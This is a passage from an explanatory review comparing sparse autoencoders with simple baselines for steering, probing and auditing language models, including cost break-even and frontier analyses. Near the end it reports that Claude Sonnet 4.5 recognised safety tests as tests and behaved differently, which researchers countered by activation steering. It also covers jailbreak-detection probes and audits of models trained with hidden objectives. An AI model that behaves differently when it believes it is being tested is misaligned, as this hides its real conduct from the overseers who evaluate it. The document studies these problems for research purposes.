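In the benchmark's steering test, the model receives an ordinary instruction, and the method has to work the concept into the answer. Another language model rates the answer from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept ($c$), follows the instruction ($i$) and is fluent ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

which is 0 if any of the three ratings is 0.

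In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) give examples from their own experiments with this test. When they amplified a latent for alcohol and asked the model how to say "good evening" in French, it answered "Bonsoir" and added a reminder to drink responsibly. The answer got 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.5. When they amplified a latent for China and asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model gave a guide to Beijing. That answer got full marks for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so its overall score was 0.

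In *AxBench*, steering scores averaged 0.894 for prompting, 0.239 for difference-in-means and 0.165 for SAEs. The prompting baseline put an instruction to include the concept, written by a second language model, before the user's request. Difference-in-means also scored far below prompting, so the result counts against steering with a fixed direction in general, not only against SAEs.

Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that comparing steering with prompting can seem unfair, because the model was trained to follow instructions. That training is a good reason to use a prompt when the goal is to change what a model writes. But steering can show what a particular latent does inside the model, which a prompt can't do. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as a kind of controlled damage, more useful for research than for products.

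### Did the benchmark use the wrong latents?

Several researchers have argued that SAEs did badly at steering because the benchmark picked poor latents. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features*, found that most latents either respond to a concept in the input or push the output towards it, and few do both. So a latent that detects baseball well may do little to make a model write about baseball. They kept only latents with a high output score, which measures how much a latent affects what the model writes. On AxBench, at one layer, the remaining latents beat the other methods that act on a model's activations, and at another they reached 90.7% of the best method's score. These results apply only to concepts with a latent that passed the filter.

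*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports further gains in three models from choosing latents by how much they change the model's confidence in its next token.

Jørgensen and Hansen also replaced the latents' labels. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each question with topics such as "baseball", and measured how well each latent's firing predicted each tag. They dropped tags with too few posts and latents with a very low output score, then kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs. They steered Gemma-2-9B with each chosen latent, tuning the steering strength for each one.

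On several forums, the SAEs scored about as well as LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. Prompting was still better. The researchers had tuned the procedure on seven of the forums and one layer of the model, and it also worked at a second layer they had held out. But they couldn't steer Llama-3.1-8B well with a different family of SAEs.

This comparison differs somewhat from the original. AxBench starts from a fixed list of concepts and tests how well each method can produce them. Jørgensen and Hansen searched for the latents and tags that matched best, so they tested concepts that suited the SAEs. Prompting also did better with the new tags than with the old descriptions, which suggests that the tags are easier to steer towards. The LoRA score came from the benchmark's original concepts, and LoRA might also have scored higher with the new tags.

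Easier concepts don't fully explain the result, though. SAEs were rated nearly as high as prompting for including the concept, whereas the gap had been large with the old descriptions. The latents that the procedure selected also steered better than random ones when tested with the old descriptions. So the benchmark probably underestimated the best SAE latents. Comparing them with the alternatives would require training LoRA and calculating difference-in-means directions from the same tagged posts.

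The judge's errors also add noise. In one of Jørgensen and Hansen's examples, the steered model explained how to work out a tip by multiplying gold, silver and bronze medals. The judge gave this answer a score of 0 on whether it included the concept.

SAEs also did poorly on a newer steering benchmark, but the result is hard to interpret. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a test of steering Llama-3.1-8B to answer in a chosen language. Difference-in-means scored 84.5 on the raw activations and 42.3 on SAE latents. The two scores come from different layers, 20 and 25, because the study reported each method at its best available setting. Raw activations worked better in practice, but we can't tell how much of the gap is due to the SAE and how much to the layer.

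### Probing 113 datasets

AxBench measures detection on generated texts. Kantamneni and colleagues ran a broader test on 113 existing datasets, which included recognising basketball players, front-page headlines and sentences that follow logically from others. They expected SAEs to help most when training data were poor. If a few latents correspond to real concepts, a probe that uses only those latents should be less likely to be misled by accidental patterns.

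The SAE probe was a logistic regression fitted to the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five standard classifiers, ranging from logistic regression to a small neural network, trained on the raw activations.

Comparing many SAEs with many baselines risks picking winners by luck. The researchers therefore chose the method with the best validation score for each dataset, and measured whether including SAE probes among the options improved the test score. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

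The researchers also cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement at any of these settings. The SAEs also often did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. For example, one latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64, because it didn't fire on the French phrase at all.

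One experiment at first seemed to favour SAEs. The main tests used only activations at a text's last token, but researchers at Anthropic had reported a small advantage for SAE probes that used every token. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets by taking each latent's highest activation in the text. The SAE probe won on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%.

But the SAE probe now had access to every token, while the baselines still had only the last one. The researchers therefore trained a baseline that could also use the whole text:

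$$\sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$. Training finds a vector $q$, which determines how much weight each token gets, and a vector $v$, which is used to predict the property. Adding this baseline to the comparison reduced the SAEs' share of wins to 8.7%.

Anthropic's baseline had also used every token, but it took the highest value of each raw dimension, which Kantamneni and colleagues found works poorly. A latent's highest activation marks the token where it responded most strongly, but a single raw dimension usually has no meaning of its own, so its highest value is much less informative. Taking the maximum can therefore help an SAE and put the baseline at a disadvantage.

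Lamsiyah and colleagues find that this kind of choice often affects conclusions about SAEs. For example, one favourable study of SAE classifiers compared them only with baselines that used the last token. They caution against attributing all of the disagreement between studies to this choice, because the studies also differed in their data, their classifiers and how they selected latents. The wording of a prompt can matter just as much. In one study of Gemma-2-2B, an intervention on sentiment circuits raised the F1 score on film reviews by 37.19 points with one prompt template and by 2.96 with another.

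### Detecting harmful requests

In work reported in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on a more practical problem, using probes to detect whether a user is asking for something harmful. They trained the probes on harmful and harmless prompts, some with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply, and tested them on new datasets with different jailbreaks. Some prompts contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as repeating it in capital letters.

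An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new data. A single SAE latent couldn't fit even the training data. An SAE probe with around 20 latents fitted the training data but did noticeably worse on the new data. The team had predicted that a probe with few latents would not rely on accidental patterns and would work better on new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

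Part of the problem was that the SAE's reconstruction of the activations lost information. A linear probe trained on the reconstruction had an AUROC 0.048 lower on the new data than one trained on the real activations. The SAE may also have failed to learn the right concepts, or "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, but these causes are harder to separate. Smith and colleagues say they are no longer sure that even a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe on this task.

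The team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority, citing other negative results as well as their own. They still use SAEs as a tool and describe one case where an SAE helped. A latent that seemed to respond to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team corrected this and other formatting differences before running the main comparison, so the linear probe's excellent score partly depended on fixing problems that the SAE had uncovered.

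### Finding concepts that nobody specified

That example fits the main defence of SAEs. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that the negative results come from tasks where the researcher already knows the concept. Labelled examples or a prompt can specify such a concept directly, so the SAE has little to add. An SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information about the input than the original activations, so a probe on those activations starts with an advantage. But labelled examples and prompts are less useful to someone who doesn't know which concept to look for. An SAE provides a long list of candidate concepts without any labels, and the researcher can search it for those that predict something of interest.

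Their main evidence is a method for generating hypotheses from text. Suppose we have thousands of news headlines and know how many people clicked on each. The method trains an SAE on embeddings of the headlines, selects the latents that best predict clicks, and has a language model describe them. Each description becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines about protests get more clicks.

Movva and colleagues compared their SAE-based method for generating hypotheses with four alternatives on several datasets: counts of short phrases, topic models, asking a language model for hypotheses, and running the same procedure on the raw embeddings without an SAE. The SAE-based method produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than the alternatives did, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

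This use has the advantage of tolerating faulty latents. Once we have the hypothesis about protests, we can check it by labeling the headlines directly, without the SAE. A latent that misses half of the headlines about protests would be a bad detector but could still suggest a true hypothesis.

These are good comparisons, but the method's developers made them, and some of the baselines could be stronger. For example, individual dimensions of a raw embedding, like individual outputs of a feed-forward layer, have no particular reason to be meaningful. Language models have also improved a lot since 2025, so the comparison with asking one for hypotheses is worth repeating.

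Peng and colleagues also cite research that traced how a model plans a rhyme. After writing a line that ended in "grab it", the model already had an active feature for "rabbit", the word that would end the next line. The researchers hadn't known to look for this feature. But this example has no comparison with plain neurons, which revealed similar intermediate steps in the question about Dallas and Austin.

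Simple methods can also be used for discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues found that logistic regression could reveal the same dataset flaws as SAE latents. They note that SAEs still have an advantage, because a single probe gives only one direction, which an SAE can divide into several separate patterns. For instance, one latent identified headlines from Barack Obama's presidency with an AUROC of 0.782, although its description was about strings of numbers and mathematical notation. A researcher who saw that mismatch would at least know to check the dataset's formatting.

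### Finding hidden behaviour in models

Safety researchers want to use interpretability to discover unwanted behaviour that nobody has thought to test for. To practise, they train models with a hidden behaviour and have someone else try to find it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) describes an early success in which teams found a model's hidden objective using SAEs and other techniques. Because the teams combined these techniques, the result doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed.

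Later tests have been less encouraging. In *AuditBench* (2026), an AI agent investigated models with hidden behaviours and made ten guesses about each model. The most successful tools used only the models' inputs and outputs. Tools that read the activations helped with some models, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in one group, but never matched the best input-output tools. These averages combine five tools, so they are only indirect evidence about SAEs.

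Szablewski and colleagues tested SAEs more directly on small models with harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food or a habit of mentioning submarines. They found little valid signal from the SAEs and left them out of their main results. The study's other interpretability methods did much better on some models than on others with equally strong quirks, depending on how the researchers had trained the models. A method's success or failure on one set of such models may therefore depend as much on their training as on the method itself.

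## How do you judge whether an expensive method is worth its cost?

An SAE that detects a concept no better than a linear probe can still be the better choice, because the probe needs labelled examples for every new concept, while a trained SAE already has latents for many of them. But slightly better accuracy may not justify a hundred times the computation. To decide, we have to express the resources both methods use in the same units and measure fairly what we gain by using more.

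### Fixed costs and costs per use

Some of the work and computation a method requires is needed only once. For an SAE, this includes training it, describing its latents and getting the code working. Other work recurs with each use, such as running a query, labelling examples for a new concept and checking the result. Errors also recur, and someone has to catch them or accept them. Some come from the method itself, such as the information that an SAE's reconstruction loses.

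Suppose one method costs an extra $F$ to set up and then $c_{\text{costly}}$ per use, while a simpler one costs $c_{\text{cheap}}$ per use. After $N$ uses, the totals are $F + N c_{\text{costly}}$ and $N c_{\text{cheap}}$. They are equal when

$$N = \frac{F}{c_{\text{cheap}} - c_{\text{costly}}}$$

This break-even number is meaningful only if the two methods do the job equally well and someone will use them that often. The method that takes more work to set up must also take less work per use, or there is no break-even point. Integrated gradients, for example, needs many more passes per input than input times gradient, so only better accuracy can justify using it.

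### When would an SAE pay for itself?

In *AxBench*, a language model wrote the labelled examples for less than \$0.00006 each, so the 144 examples for a concept cost under one cent (\$0.00864). Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 GPU to train an SAE, which comes to \$24 at an assumed price of \$2 an hour. If finding the right latent costs nothing, the SAE breaks even at

$$\frac{24}{0.00864} \approx 2{,}800 \text{ concepts}$$

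This covers computation alone. To look up a concept by name, we also need descriptions of the SAE's 73,728 latents. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) estimates that describing all the latents of an SAE with about 25,000 would cost \$65 with GPT-4o-mini or \$1,088 with the larger GPT-4o. We might also want to score the descriptions. According to *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), having a 70-billion-parameter Llama model judge which passages fit each description would cost about \$588 per 100,000 latents. Scaling these figures to 73,728 latents gives:

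| What the fixed cost includes | Fixed cost | Break-even (concepts) |
|---|---|---|
| Training one SAE | \$24 | 2,800 |
| Training, descriptions by GPT-4o-mini | \$216 | 25,000 |
| Training, descriptions by GPT-4o-mini, scores | \$649 | 75,000 |
| Training, descriptions by GPT-4o | \$3,233 | 374,000 |
| Training an SAE for each of 26 layers | \$624 | 72,000 |

An SAE with 73,728 latents can't supply 75,000 separate concepts, let alone 374,000, so it would never pay for itself with the more expensive options. But scoring can be much cheaper. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* also tests a scorer that costs \$58 per 100,000 latents, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a cost of about \$50 for scoring with text embeddings. At \$58, the break-even point in the third row falls to about 30,000 concepts.

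Covering several layers with SAEs takes a lot of compute because each layer needs its own SAE. The same labelled examples can be used to train probes at any layer, so a researcher can compare 26 probes without collecting new ones.

Accuracy matters more than any of these prices. In *AxBench*, the SAE came close to difference-in-means only when the researchers used labelled examples to choose the latent. The SAE then needs the same examples as difference-in-means, so it saves no money per concept, and using it for more concepts never recovers the \$24.

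If we can put a price on errors, we can include them in the cost per use. A method that costs $c$ per use and fails with probability $e$, with each failure costing $L$, has a full cost of $c + eL$ per use. Suppose it costs \$1 to notice and replace a bad detector. If the SAE produces one more bad detector per hundred concepts, that adds a cent per concept, which is more than the labelled examples cost.

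Other assumptions favour the SAE. Including ten seconds of GPU time per concept to run the model on the 144 examples would lower the first break-even figure from 2,800 to about 1,700. Human time has a much larger effect. If someone spends two minutes checking each set of examples, at an assumed \$60 an hour, the simpler method costs about \$2 per concept, and an SAE with GPT-4o-mini descriptions breaks even after 108 concepts. But this assumes that nobody checks the latents, and skipping that check would be unwise given how wrong their descriptions can be.

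The number of examples is also adjustable. *AxBench* tested its own supervised method with 6 to 144 examples, and the results levelled off beyond a certain point. If 48 examples were enough, the SAE would need about 8,300 concepts to break even. For someone who downloads a published SAE with descriptions, the fixed cost is close to zero, so the choice should depend mainly on accuracy.

### Accuracy-cost frontiers

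When the method with the higher upfront cost also has a higher cost per use, there is no break-even point, and we need to know how much accuracy the extra cost adds. To find out, we plot each method's accuracy against its cost and remove any method if another is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The remaining methods form the accuracy-cost frontier, and the choice among them depends on the budget.

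In September 2026 Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, measured such a frontier for training data attribution, which estimates how much each training example affected a model's output. They trained existing models further on 512 short passages. They then repeated this training 50 times, leaving out a different passage each time, and recorded how the loss changed on 64 other passages. A method's accuracy was the rank correlation between its scores and these measured changes. These are the results for OLMo-3-7B, with the time for all 64 passages on one B200 GPU:

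| Method | Correlation | Seconds | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, small sample of gradients | 0.437 | 73 | 136 |
| AdamW-influence, larger sample | 0.633 | 170 | 138 |
| EK-FAC, compressed | 0.303 | 126 | 40 |
| EK-FAC, full | 0.402 | 3,444 | 139 |
| TrackStar | 0.374 | 368 | 56 |

AdamW-influence follows a training example's effect through the later training steps, while EK-FAC and TrackStar use only the finished model. If we compare the methods only on time and accuracy, every other method is slower and less accurate than at least one of the two versions of AdamW-influence. Full EK-FAC takes 20 times as long as the better version and is much less accurate.

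The frontier depends on which resource we count. On a GPU with 80 GB of memory, only compressed EK-FAC and TrackStar would fit. The times leave out training, on the grounds that someone trains the model anyway. But AdamW-influence needs information recorded during training, so a researcher who has only the finished model can't use it. For that researcher, the other three rows form the frontier, and full EK-FAC takes nine times as long as TrackStar for a correlation that is 0.028 higher.

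The results also vary between models. A method called SOURCE scored 0.773 on GPT-2 but only 0.275 on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, where it took nearly eight hours.

The accuracy comparison leaves out the obvious simple baseline, the dot product between the gradients of two examples, so we can't tell from it whether any of these methods is needed. In a separate timing test on Pythia-410M, the dot product took 41 seconds for one query and compressed EK-FAC took 58, so the simpler method would save little time there. EK-FAC took 59 seconds for 16 queries, or less than 4 per query, because nearly all of its work is the same however many queries there are. Anyone plotting a frontier should therefore specify the number of queries.

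### Equal tuning, and the right baseline

A baseline can lose only because nobody tuned it. Suppose two methods are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.02. If a researcher tries 20 settings of one and a single setting of the other, the best of the 20 will score about 0.037 higher on average. Testing the chosen setting on new data removes this chance advantage. But if the settings really differ in quality, the comparison still favors the tuned method, because the researcher never looked for a better setting of the baseline.

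*AxBench* tried 14 strengths for each steering method and concept, chose the best on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half. Prompting had no strength to adjust but still outperformed the steering methods, so extra tuning of this kind can't explain its lead.

Methods run with the same settings may not be equally well tuned. At one of Korznikov and colleagues' three test sites, a JumpReLU SAE with a frozen decoder explained none of the variance, and its probing score was exactly at chance. The same design with a different random distribution explained 29%. A researcher who tried only the first version could have mistaken a failed training run for evidence that learned directions matter.

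The comparison also depends on whether the methods get the same number of trials or the same amount of computation. The 12 hours it takes to train one SAE would be enough to train thousands of small probes. If a paper reports each method's best validation score after 1, 10 and 100 trials, along with the time taken, readers can compare the methods either way.

A method's gain should be measured against the best simple method, chosen on validation data, rather than against chance. In *AxBench*, an SAE latent chosen with labelled examples scored 0.417 AUROC above chance but only 0.003 above word counts.

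The choice of zero point matters for explanations of whole models too. One way to score an explanation is to substitute it for part of the model and measure how much performance it restores, on a scale where a very crude replacement scores zero. In the dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one participant pointed out that GPT-2 small is most of the way to GPT-4 on such a scale, and roughly estimated that an explanation restoring less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would bring it down to the level of GPT-3.5. An explanation that restored 90% could then leave out everything GPT-4 does better than weaker models. The other participant replied that the important differences may be concentrated in a few places, which a good explanation might still cover. Setting the zero at a weaker model's performance would at least make the shortfall obvious.

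### Pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025 the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind made comparisons of this kind central to how it chooses research, an approach it calls pragmatic interpretability. Nanda writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team spent the first half of 2024 improving SAEs' reconstruction scores and learned little about whether SAEs were useful. The team learned more once it tried to use them for specific tasks.

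In this approach, the researcher starts with a long-term goal, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when they recognise a test, and picks a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that stands in for that goal. The researcher first tries simple methods such as prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, probes and steering vectors. More complex methods are worth trying only if these fail. Researchers can still explore out of curiosity, but the team aims to check after two weeks whether the work has produced anything they can confirm on an objective task.

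Nanda's main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests because it had recognised that they were tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference in activations between prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted it from the model's activations. The model then seemed to stop treating the tests as tests, so the researchers could measure its behaviour again. This took far less work than reverse-engineering the model would have.

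One objection to proxy tasks is that researchers can get better at them without getting closer to the goal. A lie detector might do well on a benchmark by noticing when a model writes that it plans to lie, but miss every lie the model doesn't announce. Testing on a second proxy task that nobody used during development would help catch this, but no current test can guarantee a method will work on future models.

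The blogger yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, argues that understanding a model and improving a metric are separate goals, and that researchers who pursue both tend to favor the metric. Working with a model's internals takes extra effort, but the results are judged against methods that don't require it. Work that improves understanding without beating a baseline may then be dropped. One of yogesh's examples is natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026 to translate activations into readable text. Anthropic acknowledges that the text can describe things that aren't in the activation, and yogesh concludes that the method may fail at both goals. Such errors are a serious problem for a monitoring system that relies on the text, but they matter less if researchers treat the text as a hypothesis and test it by other means.

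A comparison with today's baselines doesn't have to determine funding, since it can't measure benefits of understanding that may appear only years later. The sceptical participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* was happy to subsidise promising work before it became competitive, as a government might support a young industry, provided that someone still made the final comparison. A researcher can report that a method currently loses to a linear probe and keep working on it.

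Simple methods can also miss what nobody has thought to label. Advocates of the pragmatic position largely accept this, and Nanda still recommends SAEs for suggesting unexpected hypotheses. A language model given the same texts and the same amount of computation is a fairer baseline for that use than a probe.

### An order of comparisons

The following order puts the quick comparisons first:

1. Write down the claim, the score and the size of gain that would matter, and set aside data for the final test.
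2. Work out what guessing or a random ranking would score.
3. Try a method that sees only the words, such as a lookup table, word counts or word frequency.
4. Try the simplest method that has the same information as the one under test, and tune it equally.
5. Compare the chosen components with random ones from the same layers.
6. Repeat the analysis on untrained networks.
7. Randomise parts of the method itself, as with partly frozen SAEs.

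The last two steps can be expensive. Comparing an SAE with 20 untrained networks means training 20 more SAEs. At 12 GPU-hours each, that would take 240 GPU-hours and cost \$480 at the price assumed earlier. Three partly frozen SAEs would cost \$72. If word counts already account for a result, the researcher can stop at the third step and revise the claim.

Few claims need every comparison:

| Claim | What it needs | What it can skip |
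|---|---|---|
| This detector works on new texts | Word counts, the best simple detector | Random components, untrained networks |
| The model relies on these components for this task | Matched random components, other tasks | Untrained networks, simpler methods |
| The network learned this in training | Untrained networks, word identity and frequency | Simpler methods |
| This method ranks components better than others | A random ranking, the best simple ranking | Untrained networks |
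| This SAE found the network's own features | All seven steps | Nothing |
| This tool led us to a flaw in the data | A direct check of the flaw | The rest, unless the claim is that simpler tools would have missed it |

### Reporting a negative result

A single experiment can't show that SAEs don't help in general. A useful report names the model, layers, SAEs and baselines, and gives the tuning budget for each method. It also gives the size of the difference with a confidence interval, because "no significant improvement" can mean either that the methods are about equal or that the experiment was too small to detect a difference.

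Suppose a researcher compares an SAE probe with logistic regression on 100 datasets. The SAE probe's AUROC is 0.004 lower on average, and the differences between the two have a standard deviation of 0.05. The 95% confidence interval is then

$$-0.004 \pm 1.98 \times \frac{0.05}{\sqrt{100}} \approx -0.014 \text{ to } 0.006$$

The researcher can report that an average gain above 0.006 is unlikely on datasets like these. With only four datasets and the same standard deviation, the interval would be about ±0.08, which is too wide to rule out much.

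The report should also show that the test could have detected a success, for instance by planting a feature that the method ought to find. If one part of the method may have caused the poor result, it helps to identify that part. *AxBench*, for example, attributes some of the poor performance of SAEs to automatic descriptions that favour particular words over more abstract concepts.
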